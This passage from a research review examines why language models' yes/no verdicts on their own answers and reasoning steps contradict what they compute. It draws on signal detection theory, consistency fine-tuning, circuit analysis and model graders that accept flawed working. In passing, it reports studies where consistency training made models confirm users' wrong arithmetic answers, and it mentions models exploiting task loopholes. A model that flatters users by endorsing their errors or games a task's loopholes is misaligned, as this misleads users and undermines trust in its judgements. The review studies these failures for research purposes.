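Some of the apparent advantage in judging comes from guessing. Across basketball scores, stock-market closing prices and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 produced the correct answer 45% of the time and judged answers with a balanced accuracy of 73%. A model that could judge only the facts it could produce, and guessed the rest, would get almost the same result (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725). For the 2013 games, that calculation gives 75%, but GPT 5.4 reached 84%, so it recognised some scores that it couldn't produce.

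A further test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The researchers proposed a wrong song for a given rank and week, and checked whether the model rejected it. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs from one week earlier or later. After adjusting for the year and the number of weeks between the charts, the researchers found that the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for songs from a nearby week, for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

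Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a milder form of the multi-verse state. The result is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because each question named a week, and a new chart doesn't make last week's chart false. The models may have mixed up similar weeks. Gemini 3 Flash confused later weeks about as often as earlier ones, which fits a mix-up at least as well as it fits a model still accepting an old fact after an update.

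### Sentences that a speaker would or wouldn't say

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, compared production and acceptance using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such sentences can be true but sound absurd, which is known as Moore's paradox. They asked 12 models how likely a character called Robin was to say such a sentence in each of 12 situations. Separately, they told the models that Robin had said it and asked how likely she was to be in each situation.

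A model can fail by predicting that Robin would say the sentence in some situation but then ruling that situation out when she says it. Without reasoning, this happened in 0% to 25% of the relevant cases, depending on the model family, and turning reasoning on changed the rates by at most 11 percentage points. The opposite failure is accepting a situation in which the model did not predict that Robin would say the sentence. Its rate rose from 2–34% without reasoning to 27–58% with it. So these models also erred more often by accepting too much than by accepting too little. This evidence is indirect because the models rated what a character would say rather than producing the sentences themselves.

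### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistencies with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. They collected a model's answers and its judgements of them, discarded the pairs in which the two disagreed, and trained the model to make the remaining answers and judgements more probable. They then repeated the process with the improved model. Nobody had to supply correct answers. They reasoned that an answer is more likely to be right if the model also judges it to be right.

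Over three rounds, Alpaca-30B's average consistency on six tasks rose from 65% to 94%. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left it at 63%. The results for the two arithmetic tasks show how accuracy changed as consistency rose. In both tasks, the model already wrote out its reasoning before the first round.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition and subtraction: consistent** | 63% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
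| **Addition and subtraction: answers correct** | 67% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| **Addition and subtraction: judgements correct** | 74% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| **Changing one number: consistent** | 71% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| **Changing one number: answers correct** | 44% | 63% | 63% | 48% |

The first round improved both accuracy and consistency. After that, consistency kept rising, but accuracy stalled or fell. By the third round, more than half of the model's answers to the number-changing problems were wrong, yet the model was consistent 97% of the time. If both figures cover the same problems, it must have accepted most of its own wrong answers. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the model's judgements on this task were still 96% accurate, so the researchers may have measured that accuracy on different statements.

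In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested consistency fine-tuning on newer models. They measured the correlation between a model's probability of producing an answer and its confidence that the answer was correct. On coding problems, the method raised the correlation for Gemma 4 31B from 0.22 to 0.49. On instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, it lowered the correlation for Gemma 2 9B from 0.36 to 0.01, and the model became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

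Even an ideal model wouldn't show a perfect match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but a model should produce the common name much more often. Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by comparing how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one:

score = log P(answer | asked for a correct answer) − log P(answer | asked for an incorrect answer)

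A rare term has a low probability in both cases, so its rarity largely cancels out. When Gemma 2 9B named examples of a category, this correction alone raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore due only to how common or rare the words were.

Their training method, FLORA, uses corrected scores of this kind together with examples labelled as correct or incorrect. It raised the correlation to 0.76 on the coding problems and 0.63 on the instructions, without making the models' judgements less accurate. But the researchers scored fixed sets of candidate answers, so the results don't show that the models' normal answers improved.

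A model can agree with itself perfectly by giving the same answer every time and always accepting it, so some reward for correctness is necessary. Pres and colleagues propose maximising L + λC, where L measures performance on the ordinary training task, C measures consistency and λ sets how much consistency counts.

### Why agreement is not correctness

A model may accept its own wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh context, and on average the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than errors made by the other models, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing.

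Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models were shown the image again and answered these questions without seeing their earlier mistake, they repeated it or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

Consistency training can also make a model's faults worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, using only examples in which the user was right. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). Seven kinds of consistency training more often increased the confirmation of wrong answers than reduced it, and only 12% to 42% of training runs reduced it, depending on the method. The same methods usually reduced some other faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task, so the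 effect depends on which behaviour the training makes more consistent.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared ten commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In each test, a model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether its output had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a football stadium and listed its attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

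Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, so the researchers rescaled the results. If a model agrees with itself at rate C and guessing would produce agreement at rate p, its score is (C − p)/(1 − p), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

They then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, going from chance to perfect agreement roughly tripled the odds of reproducing a mistake.

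More consistent models made more mistakes, but within a single model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes on it. The finding rests on a comparison of ten models, which may differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The association was also much weaker without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

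A tendency to say "yes" could also explain part of the result. The rescaling removes the benefit of random guessing, but a model that approves everything can still score highly whenever approval counts as agreement. Such a model might also approve incomplete medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from a consistent use of concepts.

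## Errors that come from the yes/no question itself

The most mundane explanation for a model's yes/no judgement contradicting its correct answer is that the model got the step right, but the yes/no question fails to show it. If so, the contradiction is poor evidence about how the model solved the problem.

### How many contradictions chance would produce

A model that occasionally misjudges a step is more likely to contradict itself on a long solution, because there are more steps to judge. If it judges each of a solution's n steps correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong judgement is 1 − aⁿ. With a = 0.95 and n = 6, this is about 26%. A researcher could correctly report that such a model contradicts itself on about a quarter of the problems it solves, even though 95% of its judgements are right.

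Judgements about the same problem probably aren't independent. The share of problems containing a mistake could range from 5%, if the model misjudges either every step of a problem or none, to 30%, if no problem contains more than one mistake. A study should therefore report the error rate per judgement as well as per problem.

A study should also show that the errors depend on the problem. If the model contradicts itself on a word problem about pens, a researcher can ask it whether 3 × 7 = 21 without mentioning pens. If the model denies this just as often, the contradictions reflect its ordinary error rate in arithmetic. The researcher can also repeat the original question. A random error should recur only about 5% of the time, so an error that recurs much more often needs an explanation.

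### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Some stable mistakes come from a bias toward one of the two replies. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on true steps and 0% on false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always answers "no" also gets 50%, but if the experimenter asks only about true steps, it will seem to contradict itself on every problem it solves.

Real models can lean strongly towards yes or no without always giving the same answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models stop reasoning when told to. In one test, they turned multiple-choice exam questions into yes/no questions by proposing a single answer to each. When told to reply without reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted 53% of the correct proposals and rejected 85% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, but it would have been wrong 47%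 of the time on a test that used only correct proposals.

Because an average can hide this, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two accuracies as the score. Qwen3-4B would get 53%, and a model that always gives the same reply would get zero. The paper also found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" (affirmation bias) and others strongly towards "no". GPT 5.4 leaned slightly towards "no", since it rejected correct basketball scores more often than it accepted wrong ones.

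Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, separates a lean from a lack of knowledge. It treats each statement as producing some amount of evidence, and the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of true statements the model accepts and F the share of false ones it accepts. If the evidence for true and for false statements follows two bell curves of equal width, then:

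- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- **Threshold:** c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a model leans towards "no".

For Qwen3-4B, H is 0.529 and F is 0.148, which gives d′ ≈ 1.12 and c ≈ 0.49. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would accept about 71% of the correct proposals. It wrongly rejects 47% of them, and its bias toward "no" accounts for about 18 of those percentage points. The other 29 come from its limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning switched on, its d′ rose to about 1.69 and its threshold was close to neutral, at −0.09.

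The threshold also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that pushed models towards one reply. In the 14 comparisons where the replies had room to move both ways, the threshold shifted reliably every time, but sensitivity did so in only three. Some prompts stated what share of the texts belonged to a category. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of a "yes" by ln 16, or about 2.77. In base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, the log-odds shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount.

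An experimenter can't assume that changing a setting moves only the threshold, because it may also change the model's underlying ability to judge. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models and found that raising the temperature both moved the threshold and increased sensitivity.

### Negated wording and the order of the options

A "yes" combines a verdict on the statement, the word itself and the position of that option in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied these three separately in 1.35 million trials with ten leading models. Biases in the form of the reply were widespread but differed from model to model, and the largest came almost entirely from surface features. The questions were moral dilemmas with no answer key, but yes/no judgements on questions that do have correct answers combine the same three things.

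*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested negation using questions with an answer key. Five models judged legal texts, for example by deciding whether a sentence was a definition. One version of the question asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and another asked whether it disagreed. A consistent model should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

The published counts cover 3,394 questions in English. If a model answers "yes" more than 3,394 times across the two versions of each question, it must have answered "yes" to both versions of some questions. The number of "yes" answers above 3,394 is the minimum number of contradictions.

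| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Minimum share with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 67% | 59% | 26% |
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 42% | 78% | 20% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 75% | 53% | 28% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 38% | 92% | 30% |
| **GPT-4o** | 42% | 57% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 70B both agreed and disagreed with the same statement at least 30% of the time. The models' replies were sampled at random, but random variation alone wouldn't raise the counts of agreement and disagreement together. GPT-4o's minimum rate is zero, though its true rate may be higher.

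A tendency to reject the statement explains two of Braun's results better than Braun's own conclusion, that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. On ordinary yes/no questions, all five models rejected the statement more often than when they chose between two named options, which fits both explanations. But in the "disagree" version, where "no" means accepting the statement, all five said "no" less often than they had chosen the equivalent named option. That doesn't fit a preference for the word "no", although some models may have misread the negation. Braun notes that the rejections often improved accuracy, because some models had accepted too much before. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

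The order of the options can change a model's answers even when its overall accuracy barely moves. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points, but the model kept the same answer on just 82.5% of questions. Many of the changes must have cancelled out, so comparing average scores before and after a change of format would miss them.

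### Answering a different question

A model may also understand the words but answer a question the user didn't ask. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models 1,000 claims, half factual and half false, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options were "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", because the user has just stated the belief, but the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on factual ones.

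This gap depended on the verb. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember", but it reversed for "I seriously doubt", where the models did 14 points better on false claims. The reversal would be expected if the models were checking the claim, because a user who doubts something false is right to doubt it, and a model that checks the facts will tend to say "yes". The five largest models' accuracy on false claims also dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

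The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. In about 43% of the sampled chains of thought, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%. So the models could usually answer correctly once the prompt clarified the question, though about a fifth of their answers were still wrong.

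This experiment asks what the user believes, and a model that always said "yes" would get everything right, so it doesn't test step judgements. But a similar confusion could affect step judgements. A model asked whether "The boxes hold 21 pens" is true may check whether 21 is the answer to the whole problem and say "no" because it isn't. An experimenter could test for this by adding "before the owner gives any pens away" to the statement and telling the model to judge only that step.

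### Judging without room to reason

Judging a claim in one word can take a model more work than answering an open question. To say how many pens are in three boxes of seven, the model has to work out 3 × 7 and write "21". To judge the claim that there are 24, it has to work out 21, compare it with 24 and choose "false" before it writes anything.

To study this difficulty, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could recall almost all the birth dates and 98% of the university subjects. The researchers then trained them to answer questions that used those facts, and tested them on people who had not appeared in the training questions. For one set of questions, they gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score. The table compares models that answered immediately with models that first wrote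 the relevant fact, such as "October".

| Question | 10,000 people in training: at once | Fact first | 50,000 people in training: at once | Fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was she born in an even month?** | 76% | 94% | 95% | 99.5% |
| **Was she born in a later month than another person?** | 65% | 88% | 86% | 99% |
| **Is her subject luckier than another person's?** | 53% | 89% | 54% | 99.6% |

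Guessing would get about half of these right, so the models that answered at once did little better than chance on the last question, even though they had learned about the subjects. Training on examples that stated the fact before the answer didn't help when the model then had to answer at once. Letting it write a row of dots before its reply didn't help either, so the benefit came from writing the fact, not just from writing more.

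When the model did write the fact, most of its remaining mistakes came from recalling it incorrectly. With 10,000 people in the training data, it recalled the right month 91% of the time. Guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5% on the even-month questions, close to the 94% it got.

Whether a yes/no question is easier or harder than an open one depends largely on the work left to do after recalling the fact. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise a fact before they can produce it, which seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, but the tasks differed. Davidson and colleagues' models only had to recognise a proposed answer, and could reason first, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to use the fact, for example to compare two months.

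Allen-Zhu and Li also limit their claim to facts learned in training. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was odd or even without writing the sum, because the numbers were in the prompt. The numbers in the pens problem are also in the prompt, so their result explains errors about films and birthplaces better than it explains the denial of 21.

More recently, Lei and colleagues took exam questions with numerical answers and asked models whether a proposed answer was correct.

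| Accuracy on yes/no questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Told to give only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 82% | 81% | 60% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 81% | 79% | 70% |

Switching off the models' reasoning mode made little difference, but only because they often kept reasoning in the visible reply. Only 12% of Qwen3-4B's replies then consisted of the answer alone. When the researchers told it to give only the answer, more than 99% of its replies did so, and accuracy fell by about 21 points. A study that only switches off reasoning mode may therefore not be testing judgements made without reasoning.

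The same instruction had a different effect on open questions. When told to give only the answer, Qwen3-4B complied on 13% of them, and it got 49% right. An experimenter who used this instruction for both kinds of question would usually compare an answer that included working with a yes or no that didn't, and could mistake the difference for a contradiction.

Guessing raises yes/no scores, so the verdicts look more accurate relative to the open answers than they are. If half the proposals are correct, a model that knows 21% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 60% on yes/no questions, so Qwen3-4B's verdicts were well below its open answers once guessing is accounted for. Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to 83% of the open questions and got 40% right. Its yes/no score of 70% corresponds to knowing about 39%, so the gap disappeared when both kinds of reply were mostly bare.

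Reasoning made less difference on other yes/no questions. It raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points for three Qwen3 models on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps. On BoolQ, a collection of naturally occurring yes/no questions, it changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. In all these tests, the models were asked about the answer to a whole question, and nobody checked whether they had solved it. The tests therefore measure how hard it is to judge without reasoning first, not how often a judgement contradicts the model's own answer.

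A model can also give its verdict before doing the reasoning that should support it. When the researchers made Qwen3-235B begin its reply with "The answer is", it answered "yes" to a question about whether a crab could stretch out on a king-size mattress. It then compared their sizes and corrected its answer to "no".

### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

Researchers can sometimes avoid the yes/no question by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different pieces of text. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on grammar. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied", then asked the model whether each was a good sentence of English.

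The probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the replies across six models, the most advanced of which was a version of GPT-3.5. Models that beat chance also did better when they chose between the two sentences than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, later found that the advantage depends on model size. They tested 21 open models on similar sentences. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. Both methods were accurate overall, but they often failed on different sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

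Song and colleagues also found no sign that a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The replies may therefore draw on different knowledge from what the model uses to produce text, in which case the two could conflict even when each is usually right.

The newest results are worse for yes/no questions in particular. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on which word a sentence should stress. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, the reply should be "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". In some larger models, asking the model to choose between the two worked best. It reached 95% in Gemma 4 31B and clearly beat probabilities. Asking the model to judge one sentence at a time generally did worst, although Pasternak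 notes that better prompts might help.

Pasternak's scoring method can be adapted to steps. Let s be a statement, and define the model's lean towards accepting it as:

L(s) = log P("yes" | s) − log P("no" | s)

The model passes if L is higher for the true statement than for the false one. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 40% for 21 pens and 5% for 24 pens, with "no" taking the rest. It will usually say "no" to both, which looks like a contradiction, but it passes because L is about −0.4 for 21 and −2.9 for 24. A preference for "no" that lowers both values equally doesn't change whether the model passes. The user still gets a wrong answer about 21 pens, because of the threshold rather than the multiplication.

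### Controls, and the contradictions that survive them

Each of these faults calls for its own check.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| **Chance** | Repeat each question, and ask about the same arithmetic outside the problem. |
| **A lean towards one reply** | Ask about both 21 and 24, and report the two accuracies separately. |
| **Negation or option order** | Ask whether the statement is true and whether it is false, and swap the order of the options. |
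| **A different question** | Name the step and the moment it refers to, and try several wordings. |
| **No room to reason** | Compare answers and judgements that both come with working, and ones that both come without it. |
| **Trouble judging a statement alone** | Have the model choose between 21 and 24, and compare probabilities where available. |

None of the studies above applies all of these controls to the steps of problems that a model has solved, so the share of contradictions that the controls would remove is unknown.

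Some contradictions would remain even with better yes/no questions. A model might reject 21 in every wording, choose 24 when offered both, and answer 24 when asked how many pens the boxes hold, even with room to reason, yet still get 16 for the whole problem. Tests with open sub-questions, which a preference for "yes" or "no" can't affect, already suggest that such cases exist. One reading system gave the right year for a film promotion but named the wrong film. On the hardest collection, about 24% of GPT-5.1's correct direct answers conflicted with the answer it reached by working through the parts. Ambiguous sub-questions and grading errors may account for some of these conflicts.

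## Why checking a step can fail when computing it succeeds

A model may misjudge a step even when the question is clear, because the network components that check a result are partly different from those that compute it.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked for those components in four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). Each prompt contained a word problem about adding two single-digit numbers, a short worked solution and the words "The above reasoning is". The model had to continue immediately with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". A correct solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In the flawed versions, a wrong number replaced the 13 in the equation, the last sentence or both.

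The researchers paired each flawed solution with a correct one and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and always saying "valid" would score zero.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-Math | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing the sum** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Judging: error in the sum only** | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| **Judging: error in the last sentence only** | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
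| **Judging: same error in both** | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

Qwen-2.5-1.5B did worse than guessing on flawed solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because it tended to call them valid. Qwen-2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, caught almost every error that appeared only in the equation or only in the conclusion, but almost none that appeared in both.

### Finding the components that produce the verdict

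Bertolazzi and colleagues used a method based on activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network's components pass to one another. In its basic form, the method takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a flawed solution that it calls "invalid", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the matching correct solution, which it calls "valid".
3. Run it on the correct solution again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones.

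If the third run moves the verdict towards "invalid", that component influences the verdict.

A network has too many connections to test one by one, so the researchers used an approximation. Let z be an activation and P the gap between the model's scores for "invalid" and "valid". The effect of a swap is roughly:

(z on the flawed solution − z on the correct one) × ∂P/∂z

Here ∂P/∂z is the rate at which the gap changes as the activation changes, measured on the correct solution. For each version of the prompt, between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the gap almost exactly. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

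The circuits included several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads, linked the number in the sum to the number in the last sentence when their digits matched. All the results were between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and the comparison depended on the second digits. If 16 appears in both places, the digits match and these heads don't signal an error, even though 5 + 8 is 13.

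To test this, the researchers took solutions with 16 in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model then caught many more of the errors. But the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by about three, so the test shows that these heads can control the verdict when amplified, but doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

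### The sum arrives too late

These models read from left to right, so the network's state at "5 + 8 =" doesn't depend on the number that follows. It has therefore worked out 13 even when the solution it is judging gives 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the model computes the 13 too late to use it in its verdict.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, probes could recover the correct sum only in the higher layers. The six consistency heads were in layers 12 and 13. A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so these heads compare digits before the sum is ready.

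The researchers then made the sum available in an earlier layer. At the 1 in the incorrect "16", the model is predicting the next digit, which should be 3. They took the activity from layer 22 at that position and added it to layer 1 at the position of the 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%. To be scored as correct, the model also had to accept the matching correct solution, which is evidence against the change simply making it answer "invalid" more often.

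Writing a result down has a similar effect, because each written token enters the network at the first layer. This may be partly why Allen-Zhu and Li's models did much better when they wrote a fact before using it.

Timing doesn't fully explain the differences between models. In Phi-3, which did best on repeated errors, the probes could partly recover the sum in the middle layers, as the explanation predicts. But they could also do this to some extent in Qwen-2.5-Math, which did worst. And supplying the sum early helped Llama 3.2 only modestly.

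Other work supports the idea that a network can hold a correct result without using it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition and found that probes could recover the correct answer from the model's activations even when the model gave a wrong one. Showing that this information would change the verdict requires an intervention, such as the transfer between layers, because probes can only show that it is present.

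### What the digit comparison can explain

The study shows models accepting a false step they can compute correctly, but its problems had only one real step, so these are not answer-judgement contradictions in the full sense. The explanation also applies only when a number appears twice. If a user asks only whether 5 + 8 = 16, there is no second 16 to match.

The same mechanism could in principle make a model reject a true step. If a model has just answered 16 to the pens problem and the user asks in the same conversation whether the boxes hold 21 pens, comparing 21 with 16 would show a mismatch. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test such cases.

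They also tested only four small models on single-digit addition, and their approximation may miss parts of a circuit. They identified the circuits using only pairs that the models had judged correctly, but a circuit that explains successes may not explain failures, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. One of their tests used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", which should end in "Anna". Circuits for this task made the same choice as the whole model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

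The missing errors came partly from components that the circuits left out. Adding some of these back to one circuit raised its match with the model's errors from 14% to 75% and lowered its match with correct choices by only 0.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not test the circuits from *The Validation Gap*. This objection also applies less to the account of repeated errors than to the circuits, because Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the heads and supplied the sum on the solutions that the models had misjudged.

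### Right answers with flawed working

A model that reasons before judging can write out the sum and compare it with the proposed one. But Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that relying on its own answer gives the model a different weakness. They published the study in June and later added newer models.

The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset contains 1,001 mathematics problems, from primary-school to competition level, each with a solution that has the right answer but flawed working. The table shows the four kinds of flaw, using the pens problem as an example.

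| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| **Missing premise** | The question doesn't give the number of boxes, but the solution uses 3. |
| **Shuffled steps** | "21 − 5 = 16. 3 × 7 = 21." |
| **Missing step** | "There are three boxes of 7 pens. So 16 pens are left." |
| **Circular reasoning** | "16 pens are left because 16 is the only number that fits the conditions." |

Nine models, including GPT o1, GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. As controls, the models also graded sound solutions and solutions with both flawed working and a wrong answer. A group of 195 people did the same tasks on a smaller set of primary-school problems.

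| | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved the problem** | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| **Gave full marks to a sound solution** | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| **Marked down flawed working with a wrong answer** | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| **Marked down flawed working with a right answer** | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, GPT o1 scored 25.2%, GPT 5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Even the best model gave full marks to about one in six of the flawed solutions. People were only 6 percentage points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems.

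People's success doesn't show that they are better graders than the best models. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so some of that success may come from harsh marking. Sensitivity (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, can allow for this. It is about 1.6 for people, between 1.3 and 1.9 for GPT 5, depending on how it graded the sound solutions, and at least 2.2 for Claude Fable 5. The people also had easier problems than the models.

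### Signs that models confirm the answer

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' low scores to an answer confirmation bias. On this account, a model that computes the same answer as the solution becomes more likely to accept the solution's working. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar failure, "fallacy oversight", among known biases of AI judges.

These models' verdicts rely too much on the results they computed, whereas the models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' *The Validation Gap* failed because their verdicts did not use the results they had computed. Both findings can be true, because the models in that paper had to answer at once, while these could reason first.

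Some of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write while grading solutions, or from summaries of it where companies hide the full text. Another AI model labelled how each grader had worked. On many flawed solutions with right answers, the grader solved the problem itself and then either missed the flaw or excused it. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The labels are rough. In a check of 100 cases, the AI and a human agreed in 73 on whether the grader had solved the problem first, compared with about 51 expected by chance.

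In one case, the question was how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip. The first stop was after 20 miles and the second was 15 miles before the end. The solution said that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the answer as 25 without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the gap but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction.

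The researchers also trained probes to detect whether the working was valid, using sound solutions that a model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, an open model, the probe reached about 89% accuracy on new examples of the same kinds. It did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of flawed working. But in the examples used to train their probe, the model's verdict was always correct. The probe may therefore have learned to predict the verdict, and if so, we would expect it to fail whenever the verdict was wrong. A second probe, also trained on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, still did little better than chance on such solutions, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

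Their breakdown by type of flaw suggests the opposite. It compares how often a model rejected flawed solutions with how often a probe identified them as flawed.

| | GPT-oss-20B: verdict | Probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Circular reasoning** | 94% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Missing premise** | 68% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| **Shuffled steps** | 23% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| **Missing step** | 41% | 57% | 38% | 70% |

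If both rates cover the same solutions, the probe must have identified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted. That is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result for accepted solutions in general. The 79% figure suggests that the network often represents the wrong order but still accepts the solution.

Finally, the researchers used activation patching to test whether the right answer causes models to accept flawed solutions. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and replaced the activations for the answer with those for the answer plus one. Patching every layer switched 52% to 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", depending on the model. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best switched 14% to 47%.

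This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution regardless of the working. In one example, a solution simplified an algebraic expression by appealing to invented principles. After the answer was changed, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and still found no fault with the principles. So a switched verdict doesn't show that the right answer had kept the model from noticing the flaw. Making the same change to sound solutions would show how often a wrong answer alone switches the verdict.

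### Whether the flaws are errors

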